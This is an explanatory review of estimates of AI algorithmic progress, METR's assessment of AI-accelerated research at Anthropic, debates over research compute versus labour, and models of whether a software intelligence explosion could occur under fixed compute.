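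There is too little public data to say how quickly post-training is becoming more efficient. Anthropic once informally estimated a factor of 3 per year, but gave no reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, but calls the data thin. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments consider requiring companies to report such information, including their gains in algorithmic efficiency.

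### Why longer thinking has no single training-compute equivalent

The compute-equivalent gain is harder to define for reasoning models because their scores depend on how long they work on each question, which the user or tester chooses after training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index without extended reasoning and 50 with it, though its training compute was the same in both cases. An older kind of model would need much more training compute to match the higher score than the lower one, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet has at least two compute-equivalent gains.

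The gain f(C) from the first section must therefore become f(C, I), where I is the compute used for each answer. If a short period of thinking raises a model's capability by 0.12 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale and a long one raises it by 0.39, then with k = 0.168, the short period has the same effect as 2 times as much training compute and the long one the same effect as 10 times as much. This equivalence also changes with the task. Extra thinking can help a great deal with a mathematics problem, but it does little to help a model recall an obscure fact. The gain is undefined for problems that older models could not solve at any size.

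Adding training and running compute together doesn't help either, because a developer trains a model only once, so the total saving depends on how much customers use it. Suppose longer thinking lets a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match an older kind of model trained with 10²⁵, which saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training. If the model generates 10,000 extra tokens per answer and uses 5 billion parameters per token, the longer thinking adds about 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer. After 90 billion answers, the extra thinking has used as much compute as was saved in training. The older model would probably be larger and use more compute per token, so the break-even point would come later.

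Most estimates use each model's score at its highest setting and ignore the cost of running it. In the comparison of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, and Qwen2.5-72B generated 8.5 million. Scher estimates that the tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. Scher doesn't think this matters much for concerns about dangerous capabilities, because even a criminal could afford most tasks. Shah replied that running costs matter for tasks at the edge of what is economically useful, where they are high enough to affect whether anyone uses AI.

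Steve Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, treating the benefits of reinforcement learning as real improvements that cannot be expressed as efficiency gains.

### The falling cost of running a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studies running costs separately, estimating how quickly the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell. It uses model prices from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplied by the number of tokens each model used to complete the benchmark, to account for the longer answers of reasoning models. The estimate includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

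The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the hardest part of GPQA and 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. Competition between companies caused some of the fall. To reduce that effect, the team looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can run because their developers publish the parameters. Their prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both tests. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a factor of roughly 3.2 for better algorithms.

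The result depends on leaving out models that were poor value. With all open-weight models included, the algorithmic gain in mathematics was a factor of 1.9 a year. GPQA prices fell by a factor of only about 1.2 a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain, so there was no measurable algorithmic gain on that benchmark. For all types of model, the price of the highest group of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest group.

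When models get smaller, the compute needed to train them can fall faster than the cost of running them. Under Chinchilla scaling, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, so a model one-third the size costs about a third as much to run but takes only a ninth as much compute to train. If a threefold yearly saving in running costs came entirely from smaller models, it could therefore correspond to a training gain of up to 9 times. The actual gain is probably lower, because developers now train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

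The cost of reaching a fixed score fell, but the cost of running the top model on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. On GPQA, holding the price constant roughly halves the measured rate of progress among the best-value models. Some of the improvement that looks like better methods therefore comes from compute that users pay for when they run the model.

### The present range of estimates

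The recent annual estimates are below. They measure different things, so their average would have no clear meaning.

| Source | What it measures | Times per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Four estimates combined, mainly of compute to run models | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Compute to run open-weight models at a fixed score | 3 | 1.4 to 7.9 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for a given time horizon | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
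| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | about 3.5 | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | Personal judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Personal judgement of catch-up progress | 20 | 2 to 200 |

In his February 2026 review, Ho gives 10 times a year as his best guess, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He did not calculate this figure from a formula and says he might give a different one on another day. He believes progress is rapid mainly because studies with different methods all found it. Estimates from computer vision and statements by AI companies also support this view. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 times a year. Ho's own example is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that used about as much training compute as GPT-3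 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He puts that improvement at 2 to 5 times a year. His overall figure also covers post-training, which he thinks existing estimates only partly capture.

The agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use the same compute estimates and Meta's model families. Ho points out that a tenfold improvement each year would imply a millionfold improvement between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, although the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data and gains that grow with compute could explain much of that improvement.

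A rate of 10-fold a year is easier to believe for the two years in which reasoning models arrived. If other methods improved 3-fold a year and reasoning added a single 10-fold gain, the total gain over two years would be 90-fold, or about 9.5-fold a year. The rate would then fall back to 3-fold a year unless developers found another improvement of the same size.

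## Compute spent on research: Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

The estimates so far count the compute used to train finished models but leave out the experiments that led to their methods. Readers of Erdil and Besiroglu's vision study disagreed about how much this matters. One reader objected to proposals to slow AI by stopping very large training runs, arguing that algorithmic progress would continue almost unchanged because researchers try out ideas in many small runs. The reader thought a ban on larger runs would at most roughly double the time AI needs to reach a given level.

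A second reader answered that compute causes algorithmic progress, because researchers find good methods through trial and error that takes a lot of compute. Even a good idea is of little use until someone has enough compute to test it. The reader gave the example of networks with shortcut connections, the main feature of ResNets, which existed by 1989 but which nobody could make use of. On this view, algorithmic progress would stall if compute stopped growing, and studies that count only the compute of finished models give a lower bound on compute's contribution.

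The first reader replied that a ban on the largest runs would not affect most experiments, and that compute would keep getting cheaper. The researchers who worked out Chinchilla scaling and more efficient Transformers had mostly run small experiments and extrapolated from them, so they knew roughly how a large run would turn out before starting it. A third reader thought large experiments probably played some part, and recalled that some quantization methods, which store a model's numbers less precisely, worked much better on models above a certain size. The largest runs had also grown so fast that experiments far below the frontier still used a great deal of compute.

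Later evidence gives each side some support. Leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun needed only a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. But small experiments have also misled developers, as with Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, and Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank in larger models. If large runs were banned, researchers would probably still have plenty of ideas but know less about which ones work at scale. Such a ban would not test the second reader's claim, which is about all research compute, including small experiments.

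### A model in which experiments drive all progress

Whitfill and colleagues, whose time-horizon estimate appears in the previous section, take the second reader's position to its limit. In their model, compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the best methods, E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The larger β is, the more each improvement in methods makes new ideas harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate for A proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, so in the long run efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

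On a log scale, the team estimates that training compute accounts for 53% of the growth in effective compute. But if methods improve steadily only because experiments keep growing, compute is ultimately responsible for all of that growth. The team adopted the assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics, so the model illustrates the second reader's position but isn't evidence for it.

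Experiments take a lot of compute. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI after the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares, write that before a model's final training run, companies experiment at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Developing a model therefore costs much more than its final run.

But the model leaves out researchers, who also matter. By 2026 AI systems were doing part of the researchers' work, so outsiders had a chance to see what happens when research labour suddenly becomes more productive.

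### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for more than eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

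METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark scale like the one in *A Rosetta Stone*. Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

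The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last value may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks were also becoming too easy for the best models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

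METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, so the 80% mostly reflects AI helping human researchers.

Outsiders cannot check that figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a reader would need to separate the effects of AI, human researchers and research compute.

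The cause of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's own rules as well as for forecasts. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two conditions for its "dramatic" acceleration threshold. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

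### From faster progress to faster researchers

If overall progress doubled in speed but training compute did not grow faster, methods must have improved more than twice as fast as before. Suppose training compute used to grow 4-fold a year and better methods gave another 4-fold gain, so effective compute grew 16-fold. Doubling that pace on a log scale means growth of 16², or 256-fold, a year. If training compute still grows 4-fold, the remaining 64-fold has to come from better methods, and since 64 is 4³, algorithmic progress would be three times as fast as before.

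The multiplier depends on how much of the progress before the acceleration came from better methods. If methods had supplied two-thirds of that earlier growth on a log scale, they would have to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speedup. A 64-fold annual gain would exceed nearly every estimate for earlier years, so either methods were improving extraordinarily fast or the index overstates the acceleration.

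Cotra assumes that research labour and research compute are equally important, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. On that assumption, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive for methods to improve 2 to 3 times as fast with no extra research compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counts AI help as a fourfold speedup of labour if it is worth as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

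Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a growing speedup to keep the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12. The two numbers are close, but people often misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra assumes research compute kept growing at its old rate.

### Tadepalli's case for research compute

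Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that assumption. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Part of the acceleration that METR credits to AI would then come from the additional compute.

He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

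rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. Suppose AI makes it three times as productive:

| Labour | Research compute | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 |

With the same compute as before, progress speeds up by a factor of 3^0.55, or 1.83. An extra unit of research compute also becomes 1.83 times as useful, because there are more ideas to test. If the price of compute and the value of progress are unchanged, the company should keep buying compute until an extra unit is worth only what it costs. In this formula, that happens when the company has tripled its research compute, and progress is then three times as fast.

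The same reasoning, and so Tadepalli's conclusion, holds for other formulas in which doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, because the usefulness of extra compute then depends only on the ratio of compute to labour. The exact split of credit between the two inputs varies with the exponents. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of the threefold speedup and compute for 45%. Applying these shares to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's effect on labour and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

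In its published findings, METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but not the possibility that Anthropic had expanded its experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, relays comments from Anthropic staff that fit his account. One researcher said that people could now try ten ideas and see which worked. Another said that code was no longer the bottleneck, but ideas and compute still were.

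### How much research compute did Anthropic add?

The argument's weakest assumption is that Anthropic could buy as much compute as it wanted at a constant price. Extra compute for experiments has to come from new chips or from the chips that train models and serve customers. According to Barlark, Tadepalli accepts that the cost probably rises, and calculates that AI would get 80% of the credit only if the cost of an additional unit rose 2.5 times with each doubling of research compute.

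Greenblatt's formula gives the same result if the 80% refers to the credit shared between AI and research compute. At that cost, a company whose researchers became three times as productive would increase research compute by only about 40%. AI would contribute a factor of 3^0.55, or 1.83, and compute a factor of 1.4^0.45, or 1.16, which is an 80 to 20 split on a log scale. But if other causes still account for a fifth of the acceleration, AI's share of the total is 64%, and it can reach METR's 80% only if Anthropic added no research compute in response to AI.

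Slow reallocation would have the same effect as high costs. Tadepalli finds it implausible that Anthropic had moved less than a third of the way to the best allocation after a year, since frontier companies closely monitor how they use their chips. He also considers a much larger exponent for labour, which would give AI more of the credit. He rejects it because Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which implies an exponent below 0.55 if they divide their budgets sensibly.

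Some evidence suggests that additional compute was hard to get. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The supply of AI chips has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year, so Anthropic was already taking a growing share of it before any extra demand from faster researchers.

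The growth in spending does not by itself support Tadepalli. Steady growth in research compute helped produce the earlier rate of progress, so only growth above the old trend can explain an acceleration. If labour became three times as productive within a year, the formula requires research compute to end that year at three times its trend level. If the trend is 4-fold growth a year, that means 12-fold growth. Anthropic could have achieved part of this by moving chips from other uses, but the full increase looks unlikely while chips are scarce.

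Records of how Anthropic used its chips could show whether its research compute rose above its earlier trend, if they began before October 2025 and separated experiments from final training runs. METR had planned to check a related question, how the company divided compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project midway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three things, including compute allocation, but it gives only one snapshot of the company's own allocation, which isn't enough to show a change in trend.

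### Two meanings of "due to AI"

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. According to Barlark, Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of additional research compute, because Anthropic had a reason to buy that compute only once AI had made its researchers faster. Without AI, the company would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra experiments, so it is reasonable to call the whole effect "due to AI".

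A regulator considering a limit on research compute needs a different comparison. In the worked example, a company that could not expand its experiments would still have the faster researchers, but its progress would speed up 1.83-fold instead of 3-fold. On a log scale, the limit would remove 45% of the acceleration. Tadepalli applies his result to this question, arguing that it favours regulations that restrict research compute. His criticism of METR's 80% is therefore strongest as a warning against using that figure to predict what AI could do with a fixed supply of chips.

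### How far labour can replace compute

The effect of such a limit also depends on whether more labour can keep making up for missing compute. In Greenblatt's formula it always can, but with diminishing returns. A 100-fold increase in labour speeds up progress about 13-fold without more compute, and a large enough increase could produce any speedup.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which the scarcer input eventually sets a limit. With equal weights on labour L and research compute C, it is

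rate of progress = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, so plenty of one cannot fully make up for a lack of the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula approaches the kind Cotra and Greenblatt use. With ρ = −0.2 and compute held fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the rate of progress approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32, times its starting value. Forethought puts this ceiling at about 30, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

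The table compares this formula with Cotra's, in which progress is proportional to the square root of each input. Research compute is the same throughout.

| Increase in labour | Speedup in Cotra's formula | Speedup with ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 |

The two formulas give nearly the same answer for the increases in labour that Anthropic may have seen so far. The gap between 2.8 and 3.2 is much smaller than METR's uncertainty about the acceleration, so even a well-measured speedup at Anthropic would be weak evidence about whether a ceiling exists. METR found no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the following year, but that is compatible with both formulas, and Tadepalli takes it as a sign that Anthropic can buy more compute.

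Complementarity would also give research compute more of the credit for the recent acceleration. Barlark reports that AI's share would then stay below 75% even if the cost of extra compute rose fourfold with each doubling. A share that low requires much stronger complementarity than in Forethought's example. With ρ = −0.2 and Greenblatt's weights, AI would still get a little over 80% of the credit it shares with compute.

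Company accounts could in principle show how easily labour replaces compute. If companies shift heavily towards compute when it becomes cheaper relative to researchers, the two are good substitutes. But the prices are hard to establish. Some compute comes through partnerships, such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic, and may not be sold at market rates. Researchers receive much of their pay in shares whose value has risen enormously. The spending data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and AI researchers may need a different amount of compute to test each idea.

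## Progress if training compute stopped growing

METR studied a company whose supply of chips was still growing. Some forecasters ask what would happen if the supply stayed fixed. If AI systems could do AI research, better methods would let a developer run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and those researchers would find the next improvements sooner. Forecasters call this self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) puts the chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance that it would compress more than ten at about 20%. Those years are measured at recent rates of progress, which include growth in compute, so better methods would also have to make up for the lack of that growth.

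### The returns parameter

Most models of this feedback loop depend on r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) calls r the returns to software research. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers.

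Chan and colleagues derive the threshold from the kind of equation that Whitfill and colleagues used in the previous section, but with E as research labour instead of compute for experiments:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to the software's efficiency, A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

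growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. Progress keeps a steady pace if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three fields of AI research average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. The same calculation gives infinitely many doublings within about 19 months, which is impossible. The ninth doubling would take only about two weeks, while large training runs can last three months or more.

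*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes falls rapidly towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without doing this. An r above 1 is therefore a reason to expect acceleration, but a much weaker reason to expect growth to head towards infinity at a fixed date.

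Nobody can yet observe fully automated research, so researchers estimate r from the past:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

Both rates are logarithmic, so if methods improve 3-fold a year while research staff grows 2.3-fold, r is log 3/log 2.3, or about 1.3. Tadepalli lists published estimates of r of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 and 1.3 for computer vision, and 1.9 for language models. Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21).

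### Gains measured while compute was growing

Ho objected to such estimates in his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because developers were increasing training compute throughout the period the estimates cover. If a method's gain grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, part of the measured progress came from larger training runs rather than from research. The numerator of r is then too large for a world in which training compute stays fixed. According to Ho, existing models of the feedback loop make progress depend on research effort, or on effort and experiments, but none explicitly includes growth in training compute.

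Forethought has estimated the size of this effect from the preprint by Gundlach and colleagues. The preprint's curves imply a total gain of 21,400 times by 2025 with compute growing as it did, and 155 times with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought converts these totals into halving times of about 7 and 13 months, so holding compute fixed cuts the logarithmic rate of progress by almost half. In the example above, r would fall from 1.3 to about 0.7, and the model would predict a slowdown instead of an explosion.

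This adjustment is rough. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, a single event that is weak evidence of progress in a typical year. The result also depends on the level at which compute stays fixed, because the same switch would produce a far larger gain at 10²⁴ FLOP than at 10¹⁸.

Ho also describes an error in the opposite direction. Some estimates of r are based on methods improving 3-fold a year, while his best guess is 10-fold. If research input grew at the same rate as before, the 10-fold rate would roughly double r, because log 10 is 2.1 times log 3. But the 10-fold figure includes recent post-training, and Ho is unsure whether progress was that fast in earlier years.

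He sees several ways around the limit on training compute. AI researchers might find methods that give large gains at today's scale, or many small improvements that work at any scale. Better data, such as new practice environments for reinforcement learning, might also depend less on compute. He suspects such improvements are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. After the review, he thought an explosion was less likely than he had before, but still possible. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%.

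### Davidson's correction

Davidson agreed in a reply on 26 November 2026 that scale-dependent methods weaken the case for an explosion, but he thinks the effect is small if, as he guesses, companies measure a method's gain soon after its discovery. Suppose researchers discover a method when training runs use 10²² FLOP. If a company measures the gain only after runs have reached 10²⁵ FLOP, the result includes everything that the 1,000-fold increase in compute has added to the gain. Measuring soon after the discovery leaves most of that out.

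Davidson illustrates the correction with the invented numbers from the first section, where a company's best model of 2026 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and would have taken 10²⁶ with the methods of 2025, a gain of about 3.3. With fixed hardware, the company could not have trained a model that large, so he has it train a smaller one with the 2026 methods and the 2025 compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

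On a log scale, the correction removes 24% of the measured progress. If research staff grew 2.3-fold over the year, r would fall from 1.45 to 1.10, slightly above the threshold.

Measuring more often shrinks the bias, because compute has less time to grow between comparisons. Davidson thinks companies probably measure progress every few months. In his example, a yearly comparison overstates the gain by a third (3.3 against 2.5). If the same improvements arrived evenly through the year and the company compared methods every quarter, compute would grow only 1.3-fold between comparisons and each comparison would cover a quarter of the improvements. The overstatement for the whole year would then be about 7%.

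Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed for such a correction. His calculation requires the scaling curve of a company's older methods and the performance of its newer methods at the older model's compute, and outsiders have neither. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman also discuss the case for publication in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

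Davidson's reply is convincing for companies' quarterly comparisons, but the published estimates of r do not come from such comparisons. The language-model data, for example, span about a decade, long enough for later growth in compute to greatly increase the measured gain from an early discovery such as the Transformer. His argument therefore does little to defend those estimates. It applies to private figures, such as the rumoured gains of 10-fold a year, and he is guessing at how companies calculated them.

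The correction also covers only what compute adds to a method after its discovery, but larger runs may help researchers discover the method too. Forethought points out that a scale-dependent method is easier to recognise at high compute, where even a poor implementation may beat a well-tuned older method. If training compute stopped growing, methods that help only in larger runs would continue to look useless.

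But scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each new level of compute makes different improvements possible, the number found at earlier levels is a poor predictor of how many remain to be found at later ones. An explosion that began after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might use many methods that are unavailable at 10²⁷. This possibility makes r more uncertain but is little help in estimating its value today.

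### Efficiency returns of 1.07

The models above treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough mediocre AI researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli drops this assumption in his October 2026 paper. He divides research into many tasks that depend on one another. He also separates capability progress, which increases the share of tasks AI can do, from efficiency progress, which increases the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

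Improving only efficiency or only capability would not be enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improved, the tasks left to humans would limit progress. If AI became more capable but no more efficient, the same chips would have to cover more tasks without any increase in the total amount of AI labour. Each kind of progress has its own return, and the smaller of the two must be above 1 for an explosion to occur.

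Tadepalli's best estimate of the efficiency return is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). He gets it by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year (2.5-fold), by that of research staff, 0.86 a year (2.4-fold). His estimate of the capability return is 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22). He bases it on METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths, from which he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work humans still do.

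Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1. He warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

Whether an explosion occurs depends most on the pace of efficiency progress. Learning the true pace would remove 45% of the uncertainty about this outcome, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

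The rate of 0.92 is an average of four very different estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Logarithmic rate per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open-weight models | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image models | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Scale-independent gains in language models | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The last row spreads the 2.6-fold scale-independent gain found by Gundlach and colleagues over 11 years. It is the only estimate that is meant to exclude the effect of growing compute, but it excludes too much. It leaves out all of the gain from the Transformer, even though the Transformer also saves compute in runs of a fixed size. Using Forethought's 13-month halving time at 10¹⁸ FLOP instead would raise the rate in that row to 0.64 and the efficiency return to 1.17. Leaving the row out would raise the return to 1.26.

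Changing the measure of research input has a larger effect. Tadepalli counts only staff in his main estimate. Counting compute for experiments as well puts the growth of research input at a logarithmic rate of about 1.15 a year and lowers the efficiency return to 0.80.

In his model, "compute" means only the chips that run AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for training or experiments can't slow progress. The 49% is therefore the share of simulations that end in an explosion without those limits, and adding them could only lower it.

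Training compute may affect the efficiency rate too. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer. According to work that Tadepalli cites, cutting running compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Some of the fall in the price of running models probably came from this tradeoff, and his adjustment for cheaper hardware does not remove its effect. If training compute were fixed, developers would soon exhaust this source of savings.

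Tadepalli concludes that policymakers who want to prevent an explosion should target efficiency. In his baseline, cutting the efficiency return by about 6% would be enough. The model supports targeting efficiency, but an interval from 0.45 to 2.52 is far too wide to justify a figure as precise as 6%.

### Testing which advances need scale

Chip export restrictions create a milder version of the same situation by leaving some developers with much less compute than others. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked how much such developers could still gain from better methods. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps at high compute but helps little, or does harm, at low compute.

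The researchers first used published results to estimate the gain from each method. Then they trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time to a plain baseline. Every run lasted 50,000 training steps. They measured the gain as the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number needed with the new method.

| Method | Type | Published results | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
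|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
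| Last three together | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention saves memory, mainly when a trained model is running. FlashAttention saves time by making better use of a chip's memory, without reducing the number of operations. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that chip restrictions would slow progress but could not stop it, because some methods help even in tiny models. They also conclude that the restrictions would affect the most valuable methods, since the largest gains in their survey depend on compute.

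The experiments support the first conclusion better than the second. Two of the methods clearly helped at both sizes. But the combined gain of the "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so they may not be independent of scale. The "dependent" methods improved with size but never beat the baseline, and the team lacked the resources to test mixture of experts. The sparse attention results at the larger size are also inconsistent. The loss was 3.418, against 3.542 for the baseline, which by the team's definition should give a gain above 1, but the reported gain is 0.96.

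According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an account of the study, the team picked methods that kept appearing across families of models. Because these methods had already succeeded, the results also cannot show how often a new idea that works in a small model works in a large one.

Sanderson and colleagues' main real-world example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performs about as well or slightly worse. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a method the team classes as compute-dependent, so the example shows that a developer under export controls still had enough compute to benefit from such a method. DeepSeek's chief executive has nonetheless said that the company's problem is the ban on advanced chips, not money.

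### Training caps and smaller developers

Scale-dependence matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP using today's methods. If holding compute fixed halved the logarithmic rate of progress, it would match a run of only about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Forethought concludes that a cap would stay effective for longer than earlier estimates suggest, and that governments would have less need to also restrict algorithmic research.

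The opposite policy looks harder to carry out. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this would work, because larger runs would make scale-dependent methods both more valuable and easier to spot.

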